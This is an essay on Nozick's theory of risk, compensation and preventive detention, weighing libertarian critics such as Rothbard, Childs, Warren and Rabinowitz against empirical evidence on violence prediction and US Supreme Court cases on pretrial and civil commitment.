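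Nozick denies that it is. He thinks both considerations are weighty, and that the right answer is their "vector resultant". In physics, the resultant of two forces is the single force that has the same effect as both together. If two people pull a cart with ropes at an angle to each other, the cart moves in a direction between them because both are pulling, not because anyone is unsure which of them is. In the same way, the danger the man poses and his possible harmlessness both affect what the neighbours owe him.

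The comparison explains how a middle answer could be correct, but not why Nozick's is. Physicists can measure the two forces and calculate the resultant, but Nozick has no measure of either consideration, so someone else could accept the comparison and conclude that the neighbours owe the man $200. Compensation for disadvantages must therefore rest on Nozick's earlier argument that a dangerous person may not claim every profit he loses.

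The public may also be too poor to compensate the people it restrains. Nozick asks in a footnote whether a community of subsistence farmers could restrain anyone who would be very dangerous if left free. He thinks it could, but the farmers must give up enough to make their own position about equivalent to that of the person they restrain.

Suppose ten farmers each have a standard of living of 100 on some scale, and anyone below 95 counts as disadvantaged. Confining one of them would reduce him to 10. Raising him to 95 would take 85 units, or about 9.4 from each of the other nine, which would push them below 95 too. In Nozick's terms, the community is impoverished with regard to this restraint. If each of the nine gives up 9 units, the confined man gains 81 and all ten have 91, which leaves them equally disadvantaged.

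Nozick is less sure what equivalence means when people start with different amounts. It might require everyone to end up in the same absolute position, to lose the same amount, or to lose the same percentage. He suspects the first is too demanding if some of the unrestrained start out well off. On any of these readings, the public may not put the whole burden on the person it restrains, even if the public is poor.

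### Who decides that a person is a mechanism?

Nozick describes the exception in terms of how others view a person, but the opposite case in terms of whether the harm "really does" depend on a further decision. If viewing a man as a mechanism were enough, officials could gain the power to restrain him by changing their opinion of him. Nozick's claim is more plausible if the man must actually be incapable of deciding, but then somebody has to find out whether he is, and wrongly judging him incapable would deprive a free person of the principle's protection.

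Dershowitz describes a case that shows how badly preventive restraint can go. A Boston policeman was watching an area where several rapes had occurred when he saw a masked man force a couple out of their car. The man fought him off and fled. Shortly afterwards, the officer arrested Leroy Peterson, who vehemently denied being the man and fought back, and the officer broke his hand in the struggle. The police never found the couple. Peterson pleaded guilty to assaulting the officer and received five years in prison. Nobody charged him with a sexual offence, but two psychiatrists examined him in prison and concluded that he was sexually dangerous.

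The first psychiatrist assumed that Peterson had committed the rapes and treated his denials as a symptom. The second relied on a forty-minute interview and said he had disregarded whether the suspicions were true. Neither examination was a sound way to establish whether Peterson was the rapist, though he may have been. A man whose denials count against him also has little way to show that he can choose. The same danger would arise if psychiatrists had to decide whether someone was a mechanism. Courts that commit people to hospital for mental illness face a related problem.

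Judges can be equally confident on poor evidence. Dershowitz describes a judge who predicted that a defendant named Wiley would return to his underworld friends and that the other defendants in the case had better prospects. The Bureau of Prisons later wrote that Wiley had apparently stayed out of trouble. Each of the others had been arrested at least once since release, one of them six times.

Better diagnosis would not remove the difficulty, because many cases involve both mechanism and choice. The sleepwalker can't decide against attacking anyone while asleep, but he can decide before bed to lock his bedroom door. A contagious person may pass on a disease just by breathing near others, but Douglas notes that some carriers will infect people only if they choose unsafe sex or ignore voluntary limits on their movements. Nozick writes that restraint may seem legitimate "to the extent" that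 someone is a mechanism, which allows for degrees. But the public must either detain a person or not, and Nozick doesn't say how much capacity to choose is enough to protect someone from detention. In the sleepwalker's case, at least, others could take the modest step of requiring him to lock the door, and do more only if he refused.

### Someone who can refrain but will not

A harder case for Nozick is a man who can decide against violence but, as everyone can foresee, will not. Nozick asks in a parenthesis whether his exception should include people "incapable of deciding against acting wrongly". Even if it should, it would not include this man, because being predictable does not make a person a mechanism. An honest cashier may be so reliable that her employer can be certain she will not steal tomorrow, yet she is still able to steal.

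Dershowitz opens his article with a science fiction story that helps separate the two ideas. A machine called a sanity meter rates, without error, how dangerous each person is from zero to ten. People with high scores must lower them, and those who fail must undergo surgery or enter an institution from which nobody returns. The meter measures how likely a person is to do harm but not the cause. So two people could both score ten, one because he cannot control himself and the other because he will freely choose to attack someone. Under Nozick's principle, the public might be allowed to restrain the first but not the second.

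Unpredictability, which Leese emphasizes, is therefore not a good foundation for Nozick's view. If people were immune from restraint only because nobody could foresee their choices, every improvement in prediction would weaken their rights. Nozick had already ruled out probability as the explanation by comparing the two countries.

The difference must then rest on the person's ability to choose. Perhaps detaining someone who could refrain from doing harm denies him the chance to do so and treats him as a dangerous animal. Douglas finds no version of this argument that condemns every case of preventive detention. Barriers in the middle of a motorway stop drivers much as they would stop animals, and nobody finds them disrespectful. A government can also combine detention with therapy that appeals to a detainee's reason. The fault can't be that officials predict immoral conduct either, because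 tax authorities may justifiably watch the very rich more closely based on such a prediction.

These examples weaken the explanation more than they weaken Nozick's distinction. A motorway barrier doesn't stop drivers from doing anything they are entitled to do, while detention stops a man from going to work and seeing his friends. Nozick could say that detention violates the man's rights regardless of what officials think of him or how politely they treat him. But Nozick would then be relying on the claim that a person keeps those rights until he decides to do wrong, and the case of the man who can refrain but will not puts that claim in doubt. Corrado tries to make sense of a similar conflict between the idea that pure preventive detention is sometimes the only solution to a grave social problem and the idea that it is never appropriate.

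Suppose a town had a meter that never erred, and it showed that a man would freely decide to kill someone next week. No one could object to detaining him on the ground that the prediction might be wrong. Nozick's principle would still require the town to wait until he decided. In most cases the police could follow him and stop him once he had. If they could not act in time, a defender of the principle would have to accept that an innocent person must die so that the killer can make a choice whose result is already known.

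## Libertarian replies since 1977: may force answer a risk at all?

Some libertarians complained that Nozick was too ready to allow force against people who had harmed nobody. The best known, Murray Rothbard, was an economist and anarchist who believed private firms could supply police and courts in a free market. As Warren notes, Nozick wrote that a long conversation with Rothbard first interested him in anarchist theory. Rothbard replied to Nozick's book in 1977, and Mises Daily published a version of his reply as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*.

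### Rothbard's overt-act rule

Rothbard holds that people may use force only against someone "directly engaged in an overt act of aggression against rights". He thinks that also permitting force against merely "risky" conduct leaves no limit on when force may be used. In his view, if one person's fear of another can justify coercion, it can justify any tyranny, and Nozick's minimal state will grow into a totalitarian one. He doubts that resort detention centres would do much to prevent this.

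Rothbard offers examples that he expects readers to find monstrous. He writes that black teenage boys in the United States pose a greater risk of crime than any other group, and asks why Nozick's state should not lock them all up until they reach an age when the risk is lower. It could compensate them with healthy food, playgrounds and lessons in a trade. People also commit more crimes and drive more carelessly when drunk, so the state could ban alcohol and give drinkers free grape juice. He also cites a plan, which he attributes to a Dr Arnold Hutschnecker, to identify future criminals in primary school and lock them away.

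Nozick's further-decision principle already rules out locking up the teenagers and the schoolchildren, because a boy who has robbed nobody would still have to decide to rob someone, whatever the crime figures for his group. The principle also protects a man who drinks at home, since he endangers nobody unless he later decides to drive or start a fight. It does not protect a drunk driver, who can kill someone without making any further wrong decision. A few drinkers may lose control so completely that they no longer decide anything. Nozick's tentative exception for people who act as mechanisms might cover them, but it would not justify banning alcohol for everyone else.

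Rothbard cites Nozick's pages on the detention centres but never mentions the principle Nozick applies there. In the doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (1978), Rabinowitz, another early critic, traces the principle to Nozick's respect for individual responsibility.

Nozick's principle does give him a stopping point, but Rothbard could fairly answer that Nozick was tentative about the principle and gave no theory to support it.

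### What remains of the charge against the ban on private justice

The further-decision principle doesn't protect a man who reads tea leaves to decide whom to punish, so Rothbard's objection to banning such methods needs a separate answer.

Part of the objection rests on a misreading of Nozick. Rothbard asks what right the dominant agency has to shut down independent courts that deal only with their own clients, but Nozick says, in a passage that Warren quotes, that the agency's domain does not extend to quarrels among non-clients.

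Rothbard also asks why the independents may not forbid the dominant agency's risky methods in return. Roy Childs, another anarchist who replied to Nozick in 1977, thought a monopoly was itself a risk. As Rothbard quotes him, a monopoly settles every dispute about its own powers, and because careful prosecutions are expensive, it will probably become less careful once it has no competitors. Nozick can say that everyone has the same right to forbid unreliable methods and that only the dominant agency is strong enough to enforce that right. This explains how one agency comes to control punishment, but not why anyone should trust its trials.

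Warren adds that Nozick lets the agency forbid methods it knows too little about, as well as those it knows to be dangerous. The agency could therefore stop an independent whose procedures are careful but unfamiliar, and Warren thinks a power to act on unknown risks is very hard to limit.

Nozick has a better argument for the ban than fear, however. Rabinowitz quotes a rule from the book about acts that would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds. Someone who knows this about an act may not do it until he has ascertained, from the best possible position, that the condition holds. Hanging a man violates his rights unless he is guilty, so anyone who means to hang him must first have good evidence of his guilt. This is true even if nobody fears the hangman or can calculate how often he makes mistakes. The rule does not support locking up teenagers, since they are not about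 to do anything that needs such a justification. Rabinowitz complains that Nozick is vague about which procedure is the best available and how much worse another must be before others may forbid it.

Rothbard denies that anyone has a right to a reliable trial, because he thinks a genuine right requires other people only to leave a person alone, and a reliable trial requires the work of skilled people. But a would-be punisher can respect a right to a reliable trial by not punishing anyone, since he needs skilled investigators only if he insists on punishing someone.

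The agency must also compensate the people it restrains. The lawyer Randy Barnett objected that compensation cannot make the restraint permissible, because calling something a right means that all violations of it should be prohibited. The philosopher Eric Mack, a libertarian who agrees with much of Nozick's view, told Warren that this objection begs the question, since Nozick claims that restraining a risky person and compensating him does not violate his rights.

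Mack does see Nozick shift from treating rights as boundaries, which others may not cross without consent, to treating them by the fourth chapter as liabilities, where others may cross if they pay compensation. Mack suggests that Nozick might instead be read as starting from liabilities and arguing that rights should work as boundaries in most situations. This reading fits Nozick's argument about general fear and makes compensated restraint look less like an exception invented to rescue the state.

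Mack has also argued that Nozick's principles permit a state that taxes people, but no larger state. Warren finds that stopping point at least as hard to defend as Nozick's own. Warren sees Nozick's later career as a sign that the exceptions could not be contained, since by 1989 Nozick was calling his earlier position "seriously inadequate" and defending taxes for social programmes. This is weak evidence for a slippery slope, because the passage Warren quotes doesn't mention risk. Nozick's stated reason there is that libertarianism neglected the symbolic importance of official concern for people's problems. Nozick also said in 2001 that he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian.

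### Whether anyone can measure a risk

Childs also argued, and Rothbard agrees, that people can measure a risk only where events are random, strictly alike and repeated a very large number of times, as in a lottery or roulette. Human actions are almost never like that. On their view, any figure for the chance that a person will do harm is therefore subjective, as is the fear he causes, and nobody can say at what point an activity becomes too risky.

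This would trouble someone who wanted an exact threshold, but Nozick had already doubted that a natural-rights theory could provide one. Rough comparisons are still possible without exact figures. Rothbard himself recommends insurance to people who want to reduce their risks, and a company that insures drivers has to estimate the chance of accidents even though no two drivers or journeys are exactly alike.

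Whether an attack requires a further decision explains Nozick's verdicts on the two countries better than Childs's distinction does. Childs's distinction fits the basic cases, since the risk from a device that is random by design is measurable and the risk that a growing army will attack within ten years is not. But Nozick also let the threatened country act if nobody knew whether the device would work, and that uncertainty is no more measurable than the uncertainty about the army. The first run of an unusually large AI model would fail Childs's test too, since there has been no long series of identical runs from which to measure the risk.

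Rothbard took the idea of the "proper assumption of risk" from Williamson Evers, another libertarian. On this view, each person in a free society bears the risks to his own body and justly owned property, and may not force others to reduce them. He can buy insurance, hedge, or ask people he deals with to post a bond. Rothbard gives the example of a man so widely hated that no neighbour will trade with him or let him cross their land. Rothbard says this man must make friends or pay for allies.

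The idea is plausible in that case because the neighbours are only keeping to themselves. It is less helpful if one of them stores dynamite against the man's bedroom wall. Whether he must accept that danger depends on whether the neighbour has a right to create it, and using the word "proper" assumes an answer without giving one.

### A gun that has not fired and a bomb with a timer

In a note about protection rackets, Rothbard says that a threat of aggressive violence is itself aggression. A shopkeeper may therefore defend himself as soon as a robber points a gun at him, even though the gun may not be real. If an overt act of aggression had to include a physical injury, the shopkeeper would have to wait for the shot.

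A sniper who aims silently at a stranger hasn't threatened him in the same way, because the stranger doesn't know about it. A sensible version of the rule must still let a bystander knock the rifle aside, so it must treat aiming as the start of the attack. Warren would rely on the ordinary idea of an aggressive action, and hold that people may use force in self-defence against anyone who begins one.

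Warren considers that a supporter of Nozick might respond that the gunman has not yet violated anyone's rights, so whoever stops him is already using force against a risk, and Rothbard and Nozick disagree only about how much risk people must tolerate. Warren replies by distinguishing a victim's doubts about whether a gun is loaded from an act that merely makes a later boundary crossing more likely. An armed robber trying to enter a house has begun to cross a boundary, whereas known robbers who meet for pizza have only made a robbery more probable. Warren accuses Nozick of blurring this distinction, but the further-decision principle makes a very similar one, since the robbers at the pizzeria would still have to decide to rob someone.

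The overt-act rule is harder to apply to a time bomb. Suppose a man places one in his own garden, against his neighbour's house, sets the timer for noon the next day and goes to bed. Taken literally, the rule forbids force against him all night, because a sleeping man is not directly engaged in anything. Rothbard could reasonably answer that setting the timer was the overt act and that the aggression continues until the bomb explodes or someone disarms it. But this answer allows force before the bomb has damaged anything.

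Now suppose the man has added a random switch, so that the bomb has only a one-in-twenty chance of exploding. It would be strange to say that his neighbour must now leave it alone. The neighbour may use force against the bomb even though it will probably do no harm, because the man has already done everything needed for it to explode. Nozick reached the same verdict about the super-device. So Rothbard and Nozick are closer on deliberate attacks than Rothbard's warnings about despotism suggest. They differ much more over people who endanger others without meaning to.

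### Dangerous acts without hostile intent

Libertarians often summarize their view as the non-aggression principle, which forbids anyone to initiate force. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects that this principle treats risk as all or nothing. It must either forbid all driving or forbid anyone to forcibly stop a drunk driver until he hits a pedestrian, regardless of how likely the harm is or how useful the activity is. Nozick had raised the same dilemma for natural rights.

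A libertarian could answer with Warren's idea of an aggressive action, which he refuses to define by a probability threshold. On this view, a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger is attacking him whether the revolver holds one bullet or five, while an ordinary motorist is attacking nobody. But Warren concedes in a footnote that his approach would not obviously justify bans on drunk driving or dangerous scientific experiments.

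The overt-act rule leaves a large gap. Suppose a chemist wants to try a reaction in her flat that has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the building. She owns the flat and wishes her neighbours well. Under the overt-act rule, surviving neighbours could demand compensation after an explosion, but it is hard to see how they could stop her beforehand. Under Nozick's theory, they may forbid the experiment if the risk is serious enough, and they owe her compensation only if the ban leaves her disadvantaged. The further-decision principle does not protect her, because once she starts the reaction, the explosion will not depend on any further wrong decision.

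Warren imagines a Professor Evil who designs a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren thinks people may kill such a scientist to save the world, because the scientist is an aggressor. But a well-meaning professor might build the same machine to study it, and appealing to aggression gives little reason to stop her, however likely an accident is. If an AI training run is dangerous, its developer will usually resemble her more than Professor Evil.

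### Rabinowitz and the case for public rules

Rabinowitz wrote mainly about people like the chemist. He calls an act risky but non-aggressive if someone does it for a legitimate purpose and it creates a risk of harm to others. Driving usually qualifies, as does much pollution. A driver would be just as happy if the road were empty, whereas someone who plays Russian roulette on other people needs a victim. Nozick suggested that the player might be owed compensation for being banned from playing if his gun had 100,000 chambers and he had no other way to enjoy himself. Rabinowitz thinks the victim owes him nothing, because he could not have played without a victim.

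In Rabinowitz's terms, non-aggressive risks create an "emergent problem" for Nozick, meaning one that the judgments that seem clear in his starting point don't settle. He starts from a simplified world in which no state has yet acted, natural resources are abundant, and nobody has announced that certain acts will be punished. It seems clear in that world, for example, that people may resist and punish an assault. But if others may forbid an epileptic to drive, he is worse off than if they did not exist, and if he may drive, they are worse off than if he did not exist. Both sides have the same complaint, so the idea that nobody may use another person merely as a means doesn't settle whether he may drive.

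In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a 1977 law review article with the same title as the thesis, Rabinowitz names two restrictions that Nozick's solution obeys, the force principle and the independence principle. Under the force principle, a state may use force only where one person acting alone in the state of nature may. Under the independence principle, nobody may forcibly stop an act unless it is serious enough to stop when considered apart from what other people independently do.

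The thesis shows what follows when many small risks add up. Two communities live on opposite sides of a lake, and wind carries pollution from one community's factories to the other. Together the factories endanger people's health, but no single factory pollutes enough to justify closing it. The victims can claim compensation for actual damage, but they cannot make the other community limit its total pollution, because each owner acts independently and has agreed to no such limit.

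Rabinowitz finds no good reason to accept these restrictions. Nozick could appeal to a presumption in favour of liberty, but people who constantly fear having their plans interrupted also lose some of the value of their liberty. The presumption therefore supports a compromise between risk and safety, and that compromise may require rules for a whole population.

Rabinowitz also objects that the principle of compensation makes the risk people may impose depend on their wealth. Neighbours may close a rich man's dangerous factory and pay him nothing, because he can make a living another way. If a group of poor people open an identical factory to escape poverty, he says, the neighbours may close it only if they pay enough to end the group's disadvantage. They will probably find this too expensive and have to live with the danger. But his objection assumes that the neighbours must bring the group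 up to a normal standard of living. Rabinowitz says elsewhere that Nozick never explained what people owe someone who was below that standard before the ban. If they owe only what the ban takes away, the cost could be much lower, perhaps no more than the price of safer equipment.

Instead of Nozick's solution, Rabinowitz suggests public rules that keep everyone's risk below a specified level and ensure compensation for people injured by risky acts and people disadvantaged by bans on such acts. Among the sets of rules that do this, he thinks society should choose the one that produces the most overall benefit. He doesn't claim that this is the best possible solution, and he expects people to disagree about the details, so he would use democratic procedures to decide who makes and enforces the rules.

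Rothbard would presumably see this as the unlimited government he had predicted, since a majority could decide how much risk is too much. But the rules apply only to harm from non-aggressive acts, so they don't let the majority lock up a man because he may commit an assault. A society could limit factory smoke and forbid the chemist's experiment and still refuse to detain anyone for a crime he has not decided to commit.

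## How detention before a crime has been defended, from the 1960s to the 2020s

American states were already confining people on predictions of violence when Nozick wrote. Usually nobody could check the predictions, because people in a secure hospital have little chance to commit the crimes their doctors fear. A 1966 United States Supreme Court ruling forced New York to move almost a thousand such people, and researchers tracked what they did next.

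### The patients New York had to move

In 1958 a New York court convicted Johnnie Baxstrom of assault and sentenced him to at most three years in prison. The authorities later judged him mentally ill and transferred him to Dannemora, a hospital the prison department ran for convicts. His sentence ended in December 1961, but psychiatrists said he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital, so the state kept him at Dannemora. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection of the law because he could not ask for a jury trial, as other people facing commitment could. A jury soon freed him, and he died during an epileptic seizure a few weeks later.

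The state then moved 967 patients from its two hospitals for the criminally insane to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff had feared their arrival. In *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, a 1973 conference paper, the sociologist Henry Steadman describes what happened to them over about four years. His team collected hospital records for all 967 and coded the details for all 47 women and a random fifth of the men, 246 patients in total.

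Only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane. The civil hospitals released 121 of the 246 at some point, for an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of them, or 17 percent, and courts convicted nine, mostly of minor offences. When Steadman's team also counted incidents inside the hospitals, 20 percent of the patients had some record of assault. If keeping these patients in secure hospitals amounted to predicting that each would attack someone, that prediction was wrong for about four in five of them.

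The patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years locked up, and Steadman expected younger defendants to cause more trouble. The civil hospitals also chose whom to release, and half the patients were still hospitalized in 1970. The arrest figures could therefore be lower than if everyone had been released. However, a record of assault made surprisingly little difference to who got out, and mattered less than whether someone outside still took an interest in the patient.

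Psychiatrists may have predicted somewhat better than chance. In the two years before the ruling, they had approved 359 other patients for transfer, of whom only 6 percent had a recorded assault. But the men in that group were about ten years older, which could explain much of the difference.

Researchers later looked for characteristics that would have identified the dangerous patients in advance. Of 98 patients whom the hospitals had released, 14 were violent towards someone. Thirty-six of the 98 were under fifty and had a fairly serious criminal history. Eleven of these 36 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. Detaining the 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but 25 of them were not violent. Predicting violence from age and criminal history would have led to 28 mistakes, compared with 14 from predicting that nobody would be violent.

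That count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but many people would rather detain a harmless man than release a violent one. If we simply weigh the harms, detaining the 36 is better when preventing one person's violence matters more than about 2.3 times as much as sparing one harmless person from detention. Someone who accepts Nozick's side constraints would refuse to decide by weighing harms.

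### What risk tools can do now

Psychologists have since built more than 400 instruments for assessing the risk of violence and other offending. An assessor typically scores a person on items such as age and earlier violence, and the total determines the person's risk group. The 2024 meta-analysis *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* pooled 31 studies, covering 45,673 judgments, that directly compared these tools with interviewers' impressions. It found that the tools predicted violent offending significantly better.

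An instrument can predict violence better than an impression does and still predict it quite poorly. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of people leaving secure psychiatric hospitals, covering 36 instruments and 10,460 patients in 12 countries. Most of the studies reported only one measure, the area under the curve. This is the probability that a tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who went on to offend than to one who did not, so it would be 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect tool. For violent offending, the pooled figures for the four instruments with enough good data ranged from 0.64 to 0.72.

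Anyone deciding whom to detain also needs to know the tool's sensitivity, which is the proportion of violent people it flags, and its specificity, which is the proportion of harmless people it clears. Only nine of the 50 studies reported such figures. For violent offending, sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 and specificity from 0.55 to 0.85. Between 30 and 74 percent of people flagged as high risk went on to offend violently. Palo Alto University, summarizing an earlier analysis of 73 samples, gives an average of 41 percent.

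Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only one study checked whether the predicted percentages matched what happened. They add that a false positive, a person the tool flags who then does no harm, can be hard to interpret. He may never have been dangerous, or he may have stayed out of trouble because staff supervised him closely after seeing his score. They would not let these tools influence how long a patient stays in hospital unless validation studies show high sensitivity.

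### Why most of the people flagged can be harmless

The results also depend on how common violence is in the group that officials are screening. Suppose a town screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom will commit a violent crime within the next few years. Its screening tool has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, which matches the best result in the review on sensitivity and exceeds it on specificity.

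The tool flags 80 of the 100 people who will be violent. It also flags 990 of the other 9,900, or 10 percent. The town has 1,070 people on its list, and only 80 of them, or about 7.5 percent, are dangerous. If the town detains everyone on the list, it will hold about 12 harmless people for each dangerous one and still miss 20 violent people.

If 2,000 of the 10,000 were going to be violent, the same tool would flag 1,600 of them and 800 of the other 8,000, so two-thirds of those flagged would be dangerous. The tool would be no better at telling people apart, but violence would be much more common in the group being screened. This is why tools look more useful among patients with violent histories than among the general public, and why screening teenagers or motorists for future murderers would be hopeless.

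Criminal courts also imprison innocent people, so a defender of detention can ask why mistakes should rule out only one of the two systems. Part of the answer is that detention makes far more of them. No one would put up with a criminal court that convicted 12 innocent people for each guilty one. Better evidence could also have exposed a mistaken conviction at the time. The 990 can't produce evidence of what they will do, and the town knows when it detains them that nearly everyone on its list is harmless.

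Detaining the 80 could still be unjust. Under Nozick's further-decision principle, the town may not detain even them if their crimes depend on decisions they have not yet made. Someone who wants to detain people therefore needs both moderately accurate predictions and a reason why these particular people have no right to complain.

### Detention before trial

In 1984 Congress allowed federal judges to hold some defendants before trial because of the danger they posed to others, not only to make sure they turned up in court. The prosecution must charge one of certain serious offences and show at a hearing, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. Anthony Salerno, whom prosecutors described as the boss of the Genovese crime family, challenged the law. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to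 three.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that Congress meant to solve a pressing social problem, not to punish anyone, so the detention was regulation and required no conviction. He called detention without trial a "carefully limited exception" to liberty, citing the hearing, the list of serious charges and the legal limits on how long a trial could be delayed.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, considered a defendant whom a judge had found dangerous and a jury then acquitted. The government would have to release him, although the evidence that he was dangerous might be as strong as before. Marshall argued that the detention must therefore have rested partly on the charge, which is supposed to prove nothing. He also argued that if a restraint is acceptable whenever its purpose is regulation, Congress could impose a curfew on unemployed people after finding that they commit much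 of the violent crime and that much of it happens at night.

The majority could answer that a charge at least gives officials a reason to keep track of the defendant, which they lack for an unemployed man at home. That reason would justify bail conditions more easily than detention. Nozick would also have asked about compensation, and the statute offers none to a defendant who spends months in jail and is then acquitted.

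### People who have trouble controlling themselves

The Court has been more reluctant to allow detention when no trial is pending. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), which Corrado discusses, it refused to let the state keep a man acquitted by reason of insanity in a psychiatric hospital merely because he was dangerous. His doctors no longer thought he was mentally ill.

Two years later Kansas passed a law allowing the state to commit "sexually violent predators" after their prison sentences. It applied to people who were likely to reoffend because of a personality disorder or a "mental abnormality". Leroy Hendricks had served about ten years for molesting two boys and had a long history of abusing children. He told the court he couldn't control the urge to molest children when he was under stress, and that the only sure way to stop himself would be "to die". In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997),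 the Supreme Court upheld his commitment by five votes to four. The majority thought his condition distinguished him from other dangerous people, whom the state should deal with through the criminal law. It also treated the commitment as civil, so the constitutional bans on punishing someone twice for the same crime or under a law passed after it did not apply.

*Kansas v. Crane* (2002) addressed how much control over his behavior a person must lack before a state can detain him as dangerous. Michael Crane was a sex offender diagnosed with exhibitionism and a personality disorder. The Kansas Supreme Court had read *Hendricks* as requiring proof that he could not control himself. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the state did not have to prove a total lack of control, but did have to prove "serious difficulty in controlling behavior", enough to distinguish him from an ordinary repeat offender.

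This resembles Nozick's tentative exception for people who are incapable of deciding, but it covers more people. A man with serious difficulty controlling himself may still be able to decide against a crime, just as an alcoholic sometimes refuses a drink. Kansas had already punished Hendricks for the same kind of conduct, which makes sense only if he could have refrained. The state could consistently punish him and then detain him if he found restraint very hard but not impossible. But then his future crimes still depended partly on his decisions, so the further-decision principle would protect him from detention.

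Nozick also made restraint conditional on compensation. Kansas held Hendricks in a unit on prison grounds, and the dissenting justices objected that he had received hardly any treatment. His own statement was good evidence in his case, but other predictions of this kind look weak. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, cites studies of people whom officials referred for commitment but who went free. About 3 to 11 percent of them reoffended. The true figures must be higher because many sexual crimes go unreported, but they would have to be several times higher for most of these people to have been dangerous.

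### Detention as quarantine

Schoeman (1981), in *On Incapacitating the Dangerous*, uses a comparison with quarantine to describe a form of civil detention that might be legitimate. Public health officials can confine someone with a dangerous infection even if she caught it through no fault of her own. If that is just, it cannot always be wrong to confine a person who has done nothing to deserve it. Civil detention would require a reliable standard for judging how dangerous people are. Officials would reassess each detainee frequently and release him once he no longer posed a threat, and because the process was civil, he would avoid the stigma of a criminal sentence. Schoeman did not recommend adopting the practice, given the practical and legal problems at the time.

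This account defends detaining people solely because they are dangerous. No other ground could justify detaining someone with a clean record and no plans to hurt anybody, so this one conflicts most directly with Nozick.

Douglas asks whether detention is always worse than quarantine in at least one respect. He assumes that offenders who have served their punishment have lost no rights through their crimes. Some of the differences people mention usually hold, but not always. Being labelled "high risk" may push an offender towards crime, but quarantine can also infect a healthy person by housing her with sick people. People with HIV face stigma, as offenders do. Dangerous infections, like prison sentences, are often more common among the poor.

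A more serious objection is that the state should never make people suffer more than they deserve. Douglas replies that quarantine does this too. The main reason for the limit is to stop officials from sacrificing innocent people for a good cause. That reason applies equally to health departments, even though courts, unlike health departments, exist partly to give people what they deserve. Health officials can't leave the matter to the courts, because no court makes up for the undeserved suffering that quarantine causes. In another article, Douglas counts quarantine among measures that would ordinarily infringe a person's rights, whether or not the infringement is justified.

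The best objection to the comparison is still that the dangerous man's threat, unlike most infections, depends on what he chooses. Douglas asks in passing why the source of a risk should affect how we may reduce it. It matters at least because a man, unlike a virus, can respond to a warning, a threat of punishment or an offer of help, so officials should try those first. But this reason for delaying detention no longer applies if he ignores everything they try. Nozick needs the stronger claim that the man's ability to choose protects him even then.

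The length of confinement is a more important practical difference. A quarantine usually ends within weeks, often after a test, but no test shows that a man has stopped being dangerous, so he could be held for decades. If the comparison with quarantine justifies his detention, he should also get what Douglas says quarantined people are normally owed, which is the least intrusive confinement that works, with treatment for whatever makes him dangerous.

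The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso go further, because they doubt that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve punishment. They would replace retribution with a system modelled on quarantine. *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism* (2023) explains that the justification isn't simply that detention has the best consequences. But under this model it is hard to explain why officials should wait for a first offence. Caruso quotes a critic who points out that doctors often diagnose psychopathy at a very young age, and that confining children on that basis would clash badly with Caruso's concern for human dignity. Pereboom and Caruso have accepted that their view might allow the detention of someone who has never been violent, if serious violence were highly likely and nothing milder would prevent it. They think nearly everyone would agree in such a case.

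### Status lost through past crime

Nozick's definition of preventive detention allows a person's earlier crimes to be used as evidence of what he will do next. The philosopher and lawyer Alec Walen argues that they can also change what the state owes him. In *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention* (2011), he writes that a state must presume responsible adults will obey the law, but that someone who commits a serious enough crime can lose this presumption and then be detained for a long time if he remains dangerous. Walen thinks long-term detention of someone who has not lost the presumption denies that person's liberty altogether. For detention of less than about six months, he is willing to weigh the harms and benefits, which could allow the state to hold defendants before trial.

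If only people who have already been violent can be detained for long, a man with a clean record is safe from long detention even if his risk score is higher than a convicted robber's. A smaller proportion of those detained would also be harmless, because violence is more common among people who have been violent before.

It is hard to explain why a prisoner does not recover his status when he finishes his sentence, since people ordinarily say that he has then been fully punished for his crime. Walen can answer that losing the presumption is part of the punishment, and that the court should impose it openly at sentencing. But then the loss must be proportionate to the crime, like the rest of the sentence. A man who broke someone's jaw at twenty may deserve to lose the presumption for several years. It is much harder to believe that he deserves to lose it for life, yet the people officials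 most want to hold after their sentences are often those they expect to stay dangerous indefinitely.

### Liability from a step towards harm

Kimberly Ferzan, a legal theorist, argues in *Beyond Crime and Commitment* (2011) that a person with no criminal record can also make himself liable to restraint by starting on a crime. Her model is self-defence. If a man culpably begins to carry out a plan to harm somebody, he can no longer object to the force needed to stop him, and the state may restrain him on the same ground before he has gone far enough to be guilty of an attempt. In later work, she argues that the state should have to prove his culpability beyond reasonable doubt.

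On Ferzan's account, the man who bought petrol for his lawnmower would become liable when he soaked the rags to burn his neighbour's shed. Her account is therefore very close to the loosest version of Nozick's principle, and it adds a reason for drawing the line at that point.

The legal philosopher Douglas Husak has questioned whether the law needs this third way between punishing crimes and committing the mentally ill. If the man has soaked the rags in order to burn the shed, the state could make that a crime, and many legal systems already punish conspiracies and the possession of things that someone means to use in an offence. Ferzan's best reply is that restraint can be milder than a conviction. A judge might order the man to stay away from the shed and hand over his petrol, and lift the order when he calms down. This reply works less well for detention, because a man in a cell has no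 good way to show that he has given up his plan, so a liability that should end with the threat could last much longer.

### Punishment, open or disguised

Courts already detain many people for crimes they might commit and call it punishment. Suppose two men each steal a television. One has no record and gets a year in prison. The other has two old convictions for burglary and gets twenty-five years under a law against repeat offenders. It is hard to believe that he deserves twenty-four more years for the same theft. More likely, legislators wanted to keep him from committing more crimes.

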